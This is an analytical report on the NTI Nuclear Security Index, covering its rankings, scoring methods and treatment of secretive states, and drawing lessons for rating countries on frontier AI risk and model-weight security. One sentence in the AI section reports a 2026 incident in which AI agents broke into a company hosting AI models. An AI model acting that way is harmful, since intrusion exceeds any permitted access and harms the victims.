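# The NTI Nuclear Security Index and its lessons for rating countries on frontier AI risk

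## What the Nuclear Security Index is and why it was made

The NTI Nuclear Security Index is a public rating of how well countries protect materials that can be used in nuclear weapons, and nuclear plants where an attack could release radiation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, has published seven editions since January 2012, each with a research partner from the company that publishes *The Economist*. The partner's researchers answer a long list of questions about each country's laws, treaty commitments, stocks of material and political conditions, and turn the answers into a score from 0 to 100. *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment* describes three rankings, which together cover 175 countries and Taiwan: one for the 22 countries with a kilogram or more of bomb material, one for the rest, and one for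 the 48 countries and areas with facilities that a saboteur might attack.

A good score in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) index means that a country has the right rules, has joined the treaties, and is fairly free of conditions, such as corruption or the risk of a coup, that make rules worthless. NTI does not inspect the sites, so a good score does not show that security there works in practice. The *NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index* (2012), the report on the first edition, explicitly warned that it did not review "guns, guards, and gates", because such details should stay secret.

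### Bomb material, theft and sabotage

The two materials that can fuel a nuclear bomb are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched. Plutonium forms in the fuel of any working uranium reactor, but it stays mixed with intensely radioactive waste until a chemical plant extracts it, a process called reprocessing. This report calls both materials "weapons-usable nuclear material", and a country with at least 1 kilogram of such material a "material-holding country". NTI also counts the plutonium in fresh mixed oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium that some power reactors use. It excludes low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of most nuclear power stations, because it cannot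 make a bomb.

A bomb needs very little of either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear work, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount needed for one nuclear explosive, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of HEU. Both metals are so dense that this much plutonium would fill about half a litre, and this much uranium a little over one. In 2012, national stocks ranged from one kilogram to a thousand tonnes or more. In a thousand-tonne stock, one bomb's worth of HEU is one part in forty thousand, so its loss could be hard to detect in a stocktake.

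NTI first built the Index to address the danger of nuclear material being stolen. Its 2012 report describes terrorists overwhelming the guards at an understaffed storage site, attacking a convoy, or corrupting someone who already has access. The report also quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, who told a conference in Oslo in 2008 that much of the material reported lost or stolen is never recovered, and that much of what is recovered was never reported missing. Stolen material can cross borders and end up in a bomb anywhere. Sam Nunn, NTI's co-founder, wrote in his foreword to the first edition that thieves will go where the material is easiest to take, not where there is most of it, so everyone's safety depends on the most careless holder.

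Sabotage of a reactor or other nuclear facility can release harmful radiation without anyone stealing material or building a bomb. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *As Final Head-of-State Nuclear Security Summit Approaches, Nunn and NTI Warn* (2016) compared the potential harm to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. In a much smaller, real case, sabotage at Belgium's Doel power plant shut down a reactor in 2014 and caused about €30 million of damage. Investigators spent seven years on the case and concluded that an insider was responsible, but never found enough evidence to charge anyone, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026), which also attributes nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage to insiders. A country whose power stations run on low-enriched fuel may therefore be vulnerable to sabotage even if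 it has nothing worth stealing for a bomb.

A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, for instance from medical equipment. NTI has reviewed that risk separately since 2020, without giving scores.

### What the inspectors do not inspect

IAEA inspectors check records and quantities to find out whether a government has diverted civil nuclear material into a weapons programme or failed to declare some. The system is misleadingly called "safeguards". Inspectors can discover after the fact that material has gone, but their job does not include judging the fences, alarms or staff vetting that protect it. A commission that reviewed the agency's future in 2008 found no programme under which they systematically reported security weaknesses they happened to notice. Most people new to the Index probably assume that the IAEA already does the same work, and NTI met this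 assumption often enough to spend two pages on it in the 2012 report.

Safeguards also have large gaps in the countries that hold most of the material. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) choose which of their facilities to offer for inspection, and the IAEA, short of money, visits only a small proportion of those. On security itself, the agency writes guidance, trains people and sends advisory teams, all at a state's request and mostly with donated money. Outsiders can therefore check how well a country guards its material, but only when its government invites them.

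The law does not close this gap. The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM), which dates from 1980 and at first dealt mostly with material in international transport. In 2005 its members agreed an amendment that extends it to the use, storage and transport of civil material inside a country, and to the protection of civil facilities against sabotage. The amendment took effect only in 2016, after NTI had published the first three editions of the index. A state that ratifies it must set up laws, a competent authority and a working system of protection. But the state alone is responsible for that system, and the treaty created no inspectorate. Its members review it at conferences, the next in 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026), 47 countries had still not ratified the amendment.

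The IAEA also publishes recommendations on the physical protection of nuclear material and facilities, in a document called INFCIRC/225 (Information Circular 225). It is more practical than the treaty, with stricter measures for material that is more attractive to a bomb-maker, and NTI treats it as the benchmark for a national system. The IAEA is about to revise it. Governments are not legally required to follow the recommendations unless another agreement binds them to do so.

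According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Releasing the 2014 NTI Index, Nunn Calls on Leaders To Address Weaknesses* (2014), about 85 per cent of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material lay outside civilian programmes in 2014. Most of this material was military, and neither the treaty nor the IAEA's guidelines applied to it. Joan Rohlfing, NTI's president at the time, compared this to an aviation system that regulated 15 per cent of the planes. The comparison is fair up to a point. Armies do guard warheads, and their rules may be strict, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are.

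Besides the missing inspector, NTI faced a second gap in 2012. Governments had never agreed which security measures mattered most. There was also no official public record of how much material each state held, and states had no duty to publish even their totals. Without agreed priorities and a starting point, nobody could tell whether security was improving. A rating would supply both, though only as a proposal for governments to debate, and NTI presented its weights that way. Both gaps remained when the third edition came out. Dalton (2016) reported for the nuclear news agency NucNet that NTI still found no common set of international standards and no mechanism for holding lax states to account.

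### How NTI made the first edition

Sam Nunn, a former United States senator, and Ted Turner, a media entrepreneur and philanthropist, founded NTI in 2001. The Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States and Russia worked together to secure and dismantle weapons and material after the Soviet Union collapsed, was already partly named after Nunn. The 2012 report credits him with seeing the need for a shared public picture of nuclear security, and Rohlfing with working out what form it should take. They built on *Securing the Bomb*, a series of reports by Matthew Bunn at Harvard that NTI funded, and on the work of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts that had done much of the analysis of who held what material.

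NTI knew nuclear security but needed a partner that could build an index, so it chose the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU). The EIU was a research and forecasting business that already rated countries on political stability and corruption, with about 900 analysts and contributors in more than 200 countries. NTI designed the framework, deciding what to ask and why. The EIU gathered the data and built the scoring model, an Excel file that anyone could download and reweight. The partnership has continued, with the partner named Economist Impact for the 2023 edition and now Economist Enterprise.

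An international panel of experts helped choose the indicators and decide how much each should count. Its members came from Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Russia, South Africa, Sweden, Britain and the United States, and also included a former IAEA official and a representative of the World Institute for Nuclear Security. They did not score countries or speak for their own governments. The panel's international membership presumably gave NTI, an American organisation about to grade Russia, China and India, some protection against the charge that its standards were American. NTI also offered briefings to all 32 countries that then held material, and more than half of them checked the data about themselves.

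NTI published the result on 11 January 2012, two months before a summit of world leaders on nuclear security in Seoul. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Launches Nuclear Materials Security Index* (2012) ranked Australia first among the 32 countries and North Korea last. Britain ranked highest of the nuclear-armed states, at tenth, and the United States was thirteenth. An error soon came to light in the figure for Norway's stock. It had put Norway ninth instead of tied with Poland for eighth, and NTI and the EIU issued a correction and an apology.

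In his foreword, Nunn hoped that an independent international body would eventually take on the assessment, with NTI updating it until then. Fourteen years later, NTI still runs it and describes the Index as the only independent, transparent assessment of its kind.

### The summits and the seven editions

The Seoul meeting was the second of four Nuclear Security Summits. President Barack Obama began the series in Washington in April 2010, when leaders from 47 countries promised steps to protect their nuclear material. Seoul followed in March 2012, The Hague in March 2014 and Washington again on 31 March and 1 April 2016. NTI published each of its first three editions in the January before a summit, when officials were deciding what their leaders would announce. The summary of *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index* links a slowdown in progress to the loss of the summits as a driving force.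 Since 2016, the gap between editions has grown from about two years to about three.

| Edition | Published | Material-holding countries | Main novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 January 2012 | 32 | First public country-by-country rating of the security of weapons-usable nuclear material |
| Second | 8 January 2014 | 25 | New indicators; 2012 scores recalculated to allow comparison |
| Third | 14 January 2016 | 24 | First ranking on sabotage; first questions on cyberattack |
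| Fourth | 5 September 2018 | 22 | No major addition |
| Fifth | July 2020 | 22 | Separate, unscored assessment of radioactive sources |
| Sixth | 18 July 2023 | 22 | No new ranking; first fall in the median score of material-holding countries |
| Seventh | 15 September 2026 | 22 | Questions on the nuclear fuel cycle and on protecting plants in war; rewritten cybersecurity questions |

The first two editions were called the Nuclear Materials Security Index. NTI dropped the word "Materials" in 2016, when it began to rank countries on their protection against sabotage as well.

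Most of the fall from 32 countries to 22 happened early. Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam gave up all or most of their material between the first edition and the second, and Uzbekistan did the same by the third. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Important Nuclear Security Progress Now in Jeopardy, According to 2018 NTI Index* (2018) added Argentina and Poland to the countries that had done so. Physics Today's *Report warns against nuclear security complacency* (2020) noted that no country had followed in the next two years, and the count has stayed at 22 since.

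The 2026 edition's main finding is that nuclear security has deteriorated sharply in the United States and Russia, which together hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material, and that the American score fell more between editions than any country's had before. Twelve other countries, some of them new to this role, have kept improving their own nuclear security and helping others improve theirs.

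### Why people who want to rate countries on AI look at it

The companies that build the most capable AI models are based in only a few countries, with the United States and China well ahead of the rest. This report calls a country a "host country" if a developer of such models trains or runs them there. Among other things, a host country has to protect the file of model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies it has the model. As with plutonium, carelessness in one country can hurt people in others, so other countries have reason to want a measure of how careful each host country is.

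Anyone who tries to supply that measure faces problems that NTI has worked on since before 2012. The most obvious is secrecy. AI developers won't publish the details of how they guard their weights, just as plutonium stores won't publish their guard rotas, so a rater has to score something public instead. Another problem is the lack of disasters to check the scores against. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb, so NTI cannot show that countries with low scores suffer more nuclear attacks. An AI rating would have the same problem for the worst outcomes, although smaller AI incidents have become common enough for the nuclear field to notice. In October 2026, NTI cited that year's Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, as a reason for nuclear sites to test their cyber defences at least once a year.

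In both nuclear security and frontier AI, the danger is also concentrated in a few countries, so a rating could persuade a hundred governments and still change little if the two that matter most ignored it.

The last similarity is that neither field has an international inspector for security, and the gap is wider for AI. The IAEA does count civil nuclear material in most countries, using agreed units, and can notice when some is missing. No international body has the right to do anything comparable with AI developers, and there is no accepted equivalent of the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. Counting would also be less useful for AI, because a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place.

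## Deciding which countries to rank together

In 2023, 127 of the 176 countries and areas in the Index had little or no material usable in nuclear weapons, and no nuclear facility whose sabotage could spread dangerous radiation beyond the site. A rater who ranked these countries in one table with Russia and the United States would have to score Iceland on how well it guards plutonium, though it has none. Full marks would fill the top of the table with countries that have nothing to guard, and zeros would penalize them for not having the material.

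NTI avoids this by ranking countries in separate tables, according to the danger they pose. After the third edition, NTI also said that this lets governments compare themselves with, and learn from, others that face similar risks. The drawbacks are that there is no overall table and many countries have two ranks.

### Three rankings and five categories

NTI ranks material-holding countries under "Theft: Secure Materials" (the theft ranking) and all other countries in the Index under "Theft: Support Global Efforts" (the support ranking). It also ranks countries from either group that have vulnerable facilities under "Sabotage: Protect Facilities" (the sabotage ranking).

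NTI sorts its questions into five categories. Quantities and Sites covers how much material a country has, in how many places, how often it is transported, and whether the stock is growing. Security and Control Measures covers the rules on guards, stocktaking, staff vetting, cyber defence and the response to an attack. Global Norms covers treaties, voluntary initiatives and the assurances a government gives others, for instance by publishing its regulations. Domestic Commitments and Capacity covers the laws that put those promises into effect and the independence of the regulator. Risk Environment covers conditions such as corruption, armed conflict and terrorism. The table combines NTI's description of the 2026 categories with the number of questions in 2023.

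| | Theft ranking | Support ranking | Sabotage ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and areas, 2026 | 22 | 154 | 48 |
| Quantities and Sites | Yes | No | Sites only, plus reprocessing and plutonium fuel |
| Security and Control Measures | Yes | No | Yes, except transport |
| Global Norms | Yes | Yes, without assurances | Yes |
| Domestic Commitments and Capacity | Yes | Yes, without the regulator | Yes |
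| Risk Environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions, 2023 | 74 | 29 | 67 |

The support ranking leaves out "Quantities and Sites" and "Security and Control Measures" because a country without nuclear material has none to count or guard. NTI worries that thieves could hide in such a country, prepare an attack there or smuggle material across it. Treaties, laws, corruption and crime all affect that risk, so the ranking keeps the categories that cover them. In the 2023 framework, the support ranking had a question on organised crime in place of the theft ranking's two questions on terrorist groups, which makes sense for a country that smugglers might cross.

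For the support ranking, NTI and the EIU started with the countries that the EIU already covered in Risk Briefing, its subscription service on operating risks. Andorra and Monaco, for example, were not on the 2023 list.

### Who counts as holding material

The technical guide to the 2023 edition, NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology*, adds two rules to the 1-kilogram threshold for the theft ranking. HEU counts even when it is in spent reactor fuel, and material counts towards the country where it is held, whoever owns it. Counting by location is surely right, because a thief has to get past the guards at the site.

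One kilogram is an eighth of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium and a twenty-fifth of that for HEU, so the threshold includes countries whose material would be useful to a bomb-maker only if combined with material from elsewhere. NTI acknowledges that some states may hold gram quantities in several places that together exceed a kilogram, but it has to rely on public information, so it groups them with states that have none. In practice, the threshold therefore applies to publicly known material. A state below it is not assessed on guards or stocktaking unless it also has a facility that puts it in the sabotage ranking.

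Military stocks, including the material inside weapons, also count towards the one-kilogram threshold. Most countries do not declare all of this material, so the researchers used estimates by the International Panel on Fissile Materials and the Institute for Science and International Security, another independent research group, as well as some governments' declarations to the IAEA about civil stocks. When a source gave a range, they took the midpoint, so 5 to 10 kilograms became 7.5. Including military material complicated the ranking, but without it the nuclear-armed states' ranks would have ignored most of what they hold.

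NTI seems to have changed how it treats military sites. In 2023 the researchers counted every site with a kilogram or more, military or civilian, but NTI's description of the 2026 edition mentions only civil sites. If that wording is exact, a warhead store no longer adds to a country's number of sites, though the material inside presumably still adds to the country's total quantity.

### Who counts as having a facility

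For the sabotage ranking, NTI looks for facilities where an attack could release enough radiation to cause serious harm to health outside the site. A country or area qualifies if it has any of these:

- a nuclear power reactor that is operating or that shut down within the past five years
- a research reactor with a capacity of 2 megawatts or more
- a reprocessing plant
- a pool of spent fuel that left the reactor within the past five years, if the pool does not belong to a working reactor

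Spent fuel becomes cooler and less radioactive with age, which presumably explains the five-year limits. A pool at a working reactor needs no separate entry because the reactor already qualifies.

The ranking grew from 45 countries and areas in 2018 to 47 in 2020, when Jordan and the United Arab Emirates were added because of new facilities, and it now has 48. Of the 47 in 2023, 20 were also in the theft ranking and 27 in the support ranking. Belarus and Italy were the only material-holding countries that the researchers did not list as having such a facility. A country preparing for its first power reactor stays out of the ranking until it has a facility that meets the test. NTI can still write about such a country, and it published an article with the 2026 rankings on how Ghana is laying the groundwork for nuclear security before it has a power reactor.

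Taiwan is the reason NTI writes "countries and areas". It appears in the support and sabotage rankings because it has its own regulator and cooperates with the IAEA. But it is not a member of the IAEA or the United Nations and cannot join most of the treaties that earn other governments points, so the researchers scored it on equivalent commitments and actions. They gave it credit for the CPPNM based on its domestic regulations. It gets the point for the 2005 amendment from the 2016 edition onwards, because a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States has legally bound it to follow the treaty and the amendment since 22 June 2014. Taiwan has also written a report like those UN members submit under Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands, and the researchers marked it by the same criteria as the others.

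### Why sabotage got its own ranking

Until 2016 the Index dealt only with theft. Spain, South Korea and Sweden have nuclear power stations, but by 2014 none of them was a material-holding country, so they were in the support ranking. That ranking covers treaties, laws and corruption but not guards. As a result, the Index did not assess how well such countries protected their reactors. NTI added the sabotage ranking because it believed the threat was widespread and a large release of radiation would have serious consequences.

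The 2016 edition added questions about cyberattack and found that about twenty of the countries assessed did not require nuclear facilities to defend against one. According to the 2023 methodology, many countries with nuclear material or vulnerable facilities still had no such regulations. Countries received credit only for rules that named nuclear facilities, not for general laws on critical infrastructure.

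Two months after the 2016 edition appeared, terrorists bombed the airport and the metro in Brussels. NTI's *Building a Framework for Assurance, Accountability, and Action* (2018) opens by describing how, in the following days, the authorities sharply increased security at Belgium's nuclear sites, took away workers' badges and sent most of the staff home. Nobody attacked the sites, but the authorities plainly thought somebody might, and that an employee could be involved.

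The questions in the sabotage ranking are mostly those of the theft ranking. The methodology compares the two line by line. Its chart has 11 questions that belong only to theft and 4 that belong only to sabotage, which leaves 63 in common. (The accompanying text gives 15 and 8, probably because it treats some reworded questions as separate ones. Either way, the 74 questions on theft become 67 on sabotage.)

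The differences follow from what the attacker wants. A thief has to remove material, so for theft NTI asks how a country measures its material, whether it keeps an inventory, how it protects transport and whether it publishes the size of its stocks. A saboteur can do the damage on site, so for sabotage it asks whether the rules control access to sensitive areas and require stronger protection for the materials and equipment whose destruction would release the most radiation.

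Those last questions proved hard to answer. Radiation falls under both safety rules, which deal with accidents, and security rules, which deal with attackers, and the two overlap in many countries' laws. Some governments also seemed to be deciding how to protect against sabotage by using the IAEA's categories for theft, which rank material by its use in a bomb. The researchers gave credit only when the security rules explicitly considered the radiological consequences.

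### One country from each side

The UAE has power reactors at Barakah and less than a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material, so it is in the sabotage ranking and the support ranking. When it joined the sabotage ranking in 2020, its lowest mark was 65, for Security and Control Measures, according to NTI's country profile *United Arab Emirates* (2020). It scored 83 for Global Norms, 89 for Domestic Commitments and Capacity, and 71 for Risk Environment. Gulf News reported that its mark for Security and Control Measures rose from 66 in 2023 to 86 in 2026 because the country had tightened its requirements on plant protection, cybersecurity, staff vetting and preparedness.

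This improvement counts only towards the country's sabotage ranking. Security and Control Measures made up 30 per cent of the sabotage score in 2023, so a rise of 20 points in that category adds six to the total. The support score, which doesn't include the category, rose by just two points, to 85. The UAE came fourth out of 48 on sabotage and fifteenth out of 154 on support. Both ranks are in the top tenth, so the gap between them mostly reflects the different lengths of the tables.

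A country can rank fourth and still have its nuclear plant attacked. The Nuclear Threat Initiative names Barakah, along with Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, as a nuclear power plant that has suffered military attacks during war. The ranking partly accounts for this through questions about armed conflict near nuclear sites, which are answered with mapped data in the 2026 edition, but most of the marks still go to laws and commitments that would not stop a missile strike.

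Australia is in both the theft and sabotage rankings. It has no nuclear power stations, but it holds a small amount of HEU and has a research reactor near Sydney well above 2 megawatts. The 2023 methodology uses Australia's theft score of 93 as its example calculation. Australia got full marks for the size of its stock and for its sites and transport, and 94 for Quantities and Sites as a whole. It got 89 for Security and Control Measures, 96 for Global Norms, 100 for Domestic Commitments and Capacity, and 89 for Risk Environment.

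The sabotage ranking does not count the size of a country's stock of nuclear material. Quantities and Sites made up 19 per cent of the theft score in 2023, while the number of sites made up 5 per cent of the sabotage score. Australia therefore loses most of the benefit of having so little to steal. If its marks in the other four categories carried over unchanged, its sabotage score would be between 89 and 94, depending on its mark for sites. The marks would not carry over exactly, because some of the questions differ, but the estimate shows how closely the two scores are tied for a country in both rankings. Most of the same answers went into each score, so a good rank on sabotage is only weak independent support for a good rank on theft.

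### Radioactive sources, assessed without scores

Dirty bombs pose a different problem because almost every country has something that could go into one. Hospitals, farms and factories use strong radioactive sources, and NTI assumes that such sources are present in, or pass through, all 176 countries and areas. The first review of their security, published with NTI's *Losing Focus in a Disordered World* (2020), had no scores or ranks. NTI's *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023) and the 2026 edition also leave the security of these sources unscored and unranked.

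Readers can look up whether each country has a regulator for radioactive sources, a law requiring security as well as safety, and a national register, and which international codes and treaties its government has accepted. NTI also looks for commitments to replace the strongest sources with other technology, such as X-ray machines. For political and criminal risks, it uses much the same data as in the rankings.

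The gaps listed in the methodology are enough to explain why NTI has not turned this information into a score. Nobody publishes the number of dangerous sources in each country. The researchers studied national regulations for the theft and sabotage rankings, but here they took the answers from existing databases. On some questions, a "No" can mean either that a country lacks the measure or that no data exist. Figures on seized firearms, used as a proxy for smuggling routes, covered only about half the countries. In 2023, NTI also measured a country's capacity to switch technology by the share of businesses that suffer power cuts and the share of adults over 25 with a degree, since replacement machines need steady electricity and trained staff. Those are reasonable proxies, but ranking countries on them would mostly show which ones are rich and well documented.

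NTI called the first assessment both a survey and a feasibility study, and it was useful as the latter. The data were good enough to support a general recommendation, and in 2026 NTI urged governments to make their commitments on radioactive sources legally binding. But an unranked list of answers attracts less notice, and neither Gulf News nor the South Korean broadcaster SBS mentioned the assessment in their reports on the 2026 edition.

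### What separate rankings cost

An edition with three rankings and an unscored assessment has no single result. NTI's website sorts the 2026 findings under four headings, and journalists choose among them. The National's *UAE ranks fourth globally for nuclear facility protection* (2026) is accurate, and its headline names the subject of the ranking. Gulf News also led with fourth place and mentioned the country's fifteenth place two paragraphs later. In South Korea, SBS's *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (roughly, "US and Russian nuclear security worsens sharply, North Korea and Iran near the bottom") covered the theft ranking, in which the US score fell from 76 to 66 and Russia's fell seven points to 47. People who read only the Emirati papers would have a very different idea of what NTI had found from people who read only SBS.

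A country with two ranks will advertise the better one. This does limited harm if the country also states what the rank measures and how many countries were ranked, since readers can then easily check both. It does more harm when the country shortens "fourth on protecting facilities against sabotage" to "fourth on nuclear security". NTI can't prevent that, but it publishes a profile of each country, so a journalist or a rival government can quickly find the other rank.

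Short tables also distort ranks. Among 22 countries, one place is nearly 5 per cent of the table, and a country can climb without doing anything, as any country just below the United States could when the American score fell by ten points. Scores are a better guide than ranks here, but only within one ranking. The UAE's 85 for supporting global efforts and the United States' 66 for securing materials come from different sets of questions, so they don't show that the UAE guards nuclear material better.

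Separate rankings still group some very different countries together. The theft ranking includes both Australia, which has a small stock, and Russia, which has hundreds of tonnes. NTI accounts for this by giving better scores to countries with smaller stocks and fewer sites. Splitting the 22 countries again, into nuclear-armed states and the rest, would make the comparison fairer, but the nuclear-armed group would have only nine countries, five or six of which publish little about their security.

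Ranking the countries separately seems worth the drawbacks. A single ranking would give one simple headline, but it would require scoring most countries on guards they have no reason to employ.

A country can also leave the theft ranking, which few ratings allow, by getting rid of its material. Ten countries had done so by 2018. A country that hosts AI developers has no obvious equivalent. Those ten moved to the support ranking, and eight of them, all except Austria and Vietnam, were still in the sabotage ranking in 2023, so NTI continued to ask how they protected their reactors. The drawback is that a government disappears from the theft ranking just when it has done the most effective thing it could do, and gets no high rank there for doing it. Each departure also changes the average of the remaining countries, even if none of them has changed its rules.

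## Choosing what to measure when sites are secret

The most useful thing to know about a plutonium store is whether its guards would stop a thief. Governments keep that secret, so NTI's researchers score what a country's published laws, regulations and licence conditions require of site operators. In the 2023 methodology, they assume that a country with the right rules is more likely to have sound security at each site.

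This claim is modest and probably true, but nobody outside government can say how much more likely, and the whole rating depends on it. A site can break a strict rule for years, or do far more than a lax one requires, and the researchers would see no difference. In his foreword to the first edition, Sam Nunn said governments must evaluate for themselves how well their guards and stocktaking work.

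Scoring a country's regulations still has practical advantages. A regulation has a date and a text, so a government that disputes its score can point to a paragraph the researchers missed, and critics can check the researchers' reading. Governments can also change their regulations. A minister whose country scores poorly on staff vetting knows which law to write, but would not know how to respond to a low score for guards' alertness, even if NTI could measure it.

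### Why NTI prefers yes-or-no questions

The NTI Index uses yes-or-no questions wherever possible. For example, a country gets one point if its regulations require nuclear facilities to protect themselves against cyberattack, and none if they don't. NTI says this leaves less room for a researcher's opinion and makes it likely that a second team looking at the same laws would reach the same score.

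The drawback is that a weak rule can score as much as a strong one. In the 2023 edition, Belgium's score for security culture (whether staff take security seriously and know who is responsible for it) rose by 50 points out of 100. According to NTI's *Strengthen Security Culture Mitigate Insider Threats*, Belgium did this by referring to security culture in its annual report or its regulations, and by requiring facilities to assess it. The indicator had three questions worth four points in all, so two new "yes" answers would account for the whole rise. Mentioning security culture in a document is a much smaller change than requiring facilities to assess it, but it counted for just as much.

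Yes-or-no questions also measure gradual declines poorly. One question in 2023 was whether a country had an independent nuclear regulator, and the answer was worth nearly eight points of a material-holding country's overall score. SBS reported that in 2026 NTI named the weakened political independence of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a main reason for the ten-point fall in the American score. Executive orders and staff cuts had eroded that independence over many months. If the question still has only two answers, the researchers had to choose when to stop counting the regulator as independent.

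The Index's researchers score some subjects on a scale, including whether a country has hosted a mission from the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). In 2020 a country got no points unless it had hosted a mission. Since 2023, it can get one point out of five for publicly requesting a mission, scheduling one or holding a workshop to prepare. It gets two for having hosted one at any time, three if that was within the past five years, and four if it has also published a summary. Publishing the full report earns five. The scale is as close as the Index comes to rewarding an actual inspection, but the score depends on inviting the inspectors and publishing their report, and their findings don't affect it.

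This method is becoming harder to apply as more regulators adopt outcomes-based regulation. Traditional, prescriptive regulations list the required measures, so a researcher can look for each one in the text. Under outcomes-based regulation, the regulator names the kind of attack a site has to withstand and lets the operator decide how. Supporters say that operators then take more responsibility and can adapt quickly to new threats, but the list that NTI's researchers are looking for may no longer exist. Some countries, for example, have replaced drug and alcohol tests at fixed intervals with "continuous" vetting, in which trained staff watch their colleagues and report odd behaviour. The 2023 researchers assessed such cases one by one, which brought back the subjective judgment that yes-or-no questions were supposed to remove. A country could plausibly lose marks for a change that improved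 its security.

### The five categories

**Quantities and Sites** is the category that depends least on rules. For the theft ranking, the 2023 index scored countries on how much weapons-usable nuclear material they held, using bands so that a small error in an estimate would not change the score. It also scored the number of sites holding the material, giving three points for one site and none for 100 or more. Finally, it scored whether the stock had grown or shrunk over the past four years, based on evidence such as dismantled warheads, research reactors converted to low-enriched fuel, or material sent abroad. If a country's plutonium merely rose and fell as its power stations used up mixed oxide fuel, the index recorded no change.

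One question under Security and Control Measures is whether a country requires a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their number, weapons and any inside help. Another is whether operators must divide a site into material balance areas, where they measure the material that enters and leaves so that they can trace a loss to one part of the plant.

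The questions about insiders are in the same category. NTI publishes a tool that shows governments how to raise their scores, and it lists five measures against dangerous staff:

- drug tests, background checks and psychological checks for people with access to nuclear material
- repeat vetting, ideally every two years or less
- a duty to report suspicious behaviour to an official authority
- constant surveillance of inner areas, both by cameras or similar technology and by having people work in pairs
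- an awareness programme for everyone who helps to operate or manage the site

In 2023 these were worth 11 points together. Vetting and its frequency made up six of them, and the duty to report only one.

Under **Global Norms**, the researchers ask whether a government has joined the CPPNM and the 2005 amendment, accepted INFCIRC/908, and reported publicly on its progress. INFCIRC/908 is an IAEA circular whose subscribers promise national measures against insider threats. In 2023, the researchers counted a public report only if it was a statement made in connection with an international conference and gave a substantial description of specific steps taken in the previous two years; news that a country had ratified a treaty was not enough.

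This category also includes the questions least directly related to physical security at nuclear sites. A government could earn points for sending a minister to the IAEA's conference on nuclear security, or for belonging to the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia set up in 2006. The initiative had 89 members when it paused after Russia invaded Ukraine, and membership still counted in the 2023 framework. The United States and Romania set up a successor, but only 63 of the countries in the Index belong to it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Russia, China and India are not members.

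For Domestic Commitments and Capacity, the researchers check whether a government has named an authority to carry out the CPPNM, whether it has a legal framework for its amendment, and how much of Security Council Resolution 1540 it has put into effect.

**Risk Environment** covers judgements about the country rather than its nuclear rules. In 2023 the researchers took most of it from the EIU's Risk Briefing, in which analysts rate factors such as social unrest, the quality of the civil service, corruption and the likelihood of an orderly transfer of power. Because the ratings are based on expert opinion, including expectations about the future, and on the EIU's proprietary work, an outsider can't reproduce them as easily as they could check a regulation.

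### Countries that keep their rules secret

Israel and North Korea publish no nuclear security regulations, and Israel does not acknowledge its nuclear programme. Iran and China publish some or most of their regulations but keep parts confidential. Scoring all these gaps as zero would have implied, implausibly, that Israel leaves its plutonium unguarded. The 2023 index instead used three kinds of substitute for the missing information, which the table lists by country.

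| Country | On-site protection | Assumed because the military or state forces are in charge | Expert opinion or secondary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Military sophistication | Vetting, transport, response to an attack, basic cybersecurity | None available |
| North Korea | Military sophistication | Vetting, transport, response to an attack | Stocktaking, vetting, transport |
| Iran | Military sophistication | Transport, response to an attack | None |
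| China | Published rules, with expert opinion on tests | None | Control measures, vetting, reporting, security culture, independence of the regulator |
| Russia | Published rules | None | Vetting, insider awareness, independence of the regulator |

The first and strangest substitute replaces the four questions about on-site protection. Soldiers or similar state forces do most of the guarding in Iran, Israel and North Korea, so the researchers used a single rating of how sophisticated each country's armed forces are. It runs from 0, for very old equipment and no military research, to 4, for new and highly sophisticated equipment and huge spending on research. The four questions would have been worth five points. NTI withheld the fifth point from all three countries because they had not shown anyone their rules.

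Using a rating of a country's military equipment to judge security at its secret sites assumes that an army with modern equipment is probably also good at guarding things. The connection is weak, because well-equipped forces can still be careless. In August 2007 the US Air Force, which would get the top rating on any such scale, mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them across the country. It took about a day and a half for anyone to notice that they were missing. The rating is still better than a guess, because researchers can look it up and apply it in the same way to each country.

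The second substitute is an inference from military discipline. If the armed forces ran a site, the researchers assumed that unpublished internal orders required armed guards, emergency plans and joint training with the police. They did not assume the same for stocktaking, which soldiers rarely do. The researchers thought it more than likely that Israel had stocktaking rules, but gave it no credit for them because, as NTI put it, "the burden of proof is on Israel".

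These inferences take a lot of judgement, as cybersecurity shows. Israel got partial credit in 2023 because its army has a unit known to defend critical computer systems. NTI made no such assumption about North Korea, and in 2026 it still found that the country lacked even basic requirements to protect nuclear facilities from cyberattack, according to SBS. North Korea's government presumably understands the danger, since it runs one of the world's most active state hacking operations, but nobody has comparable evidence that its hackers defend infrastructure.

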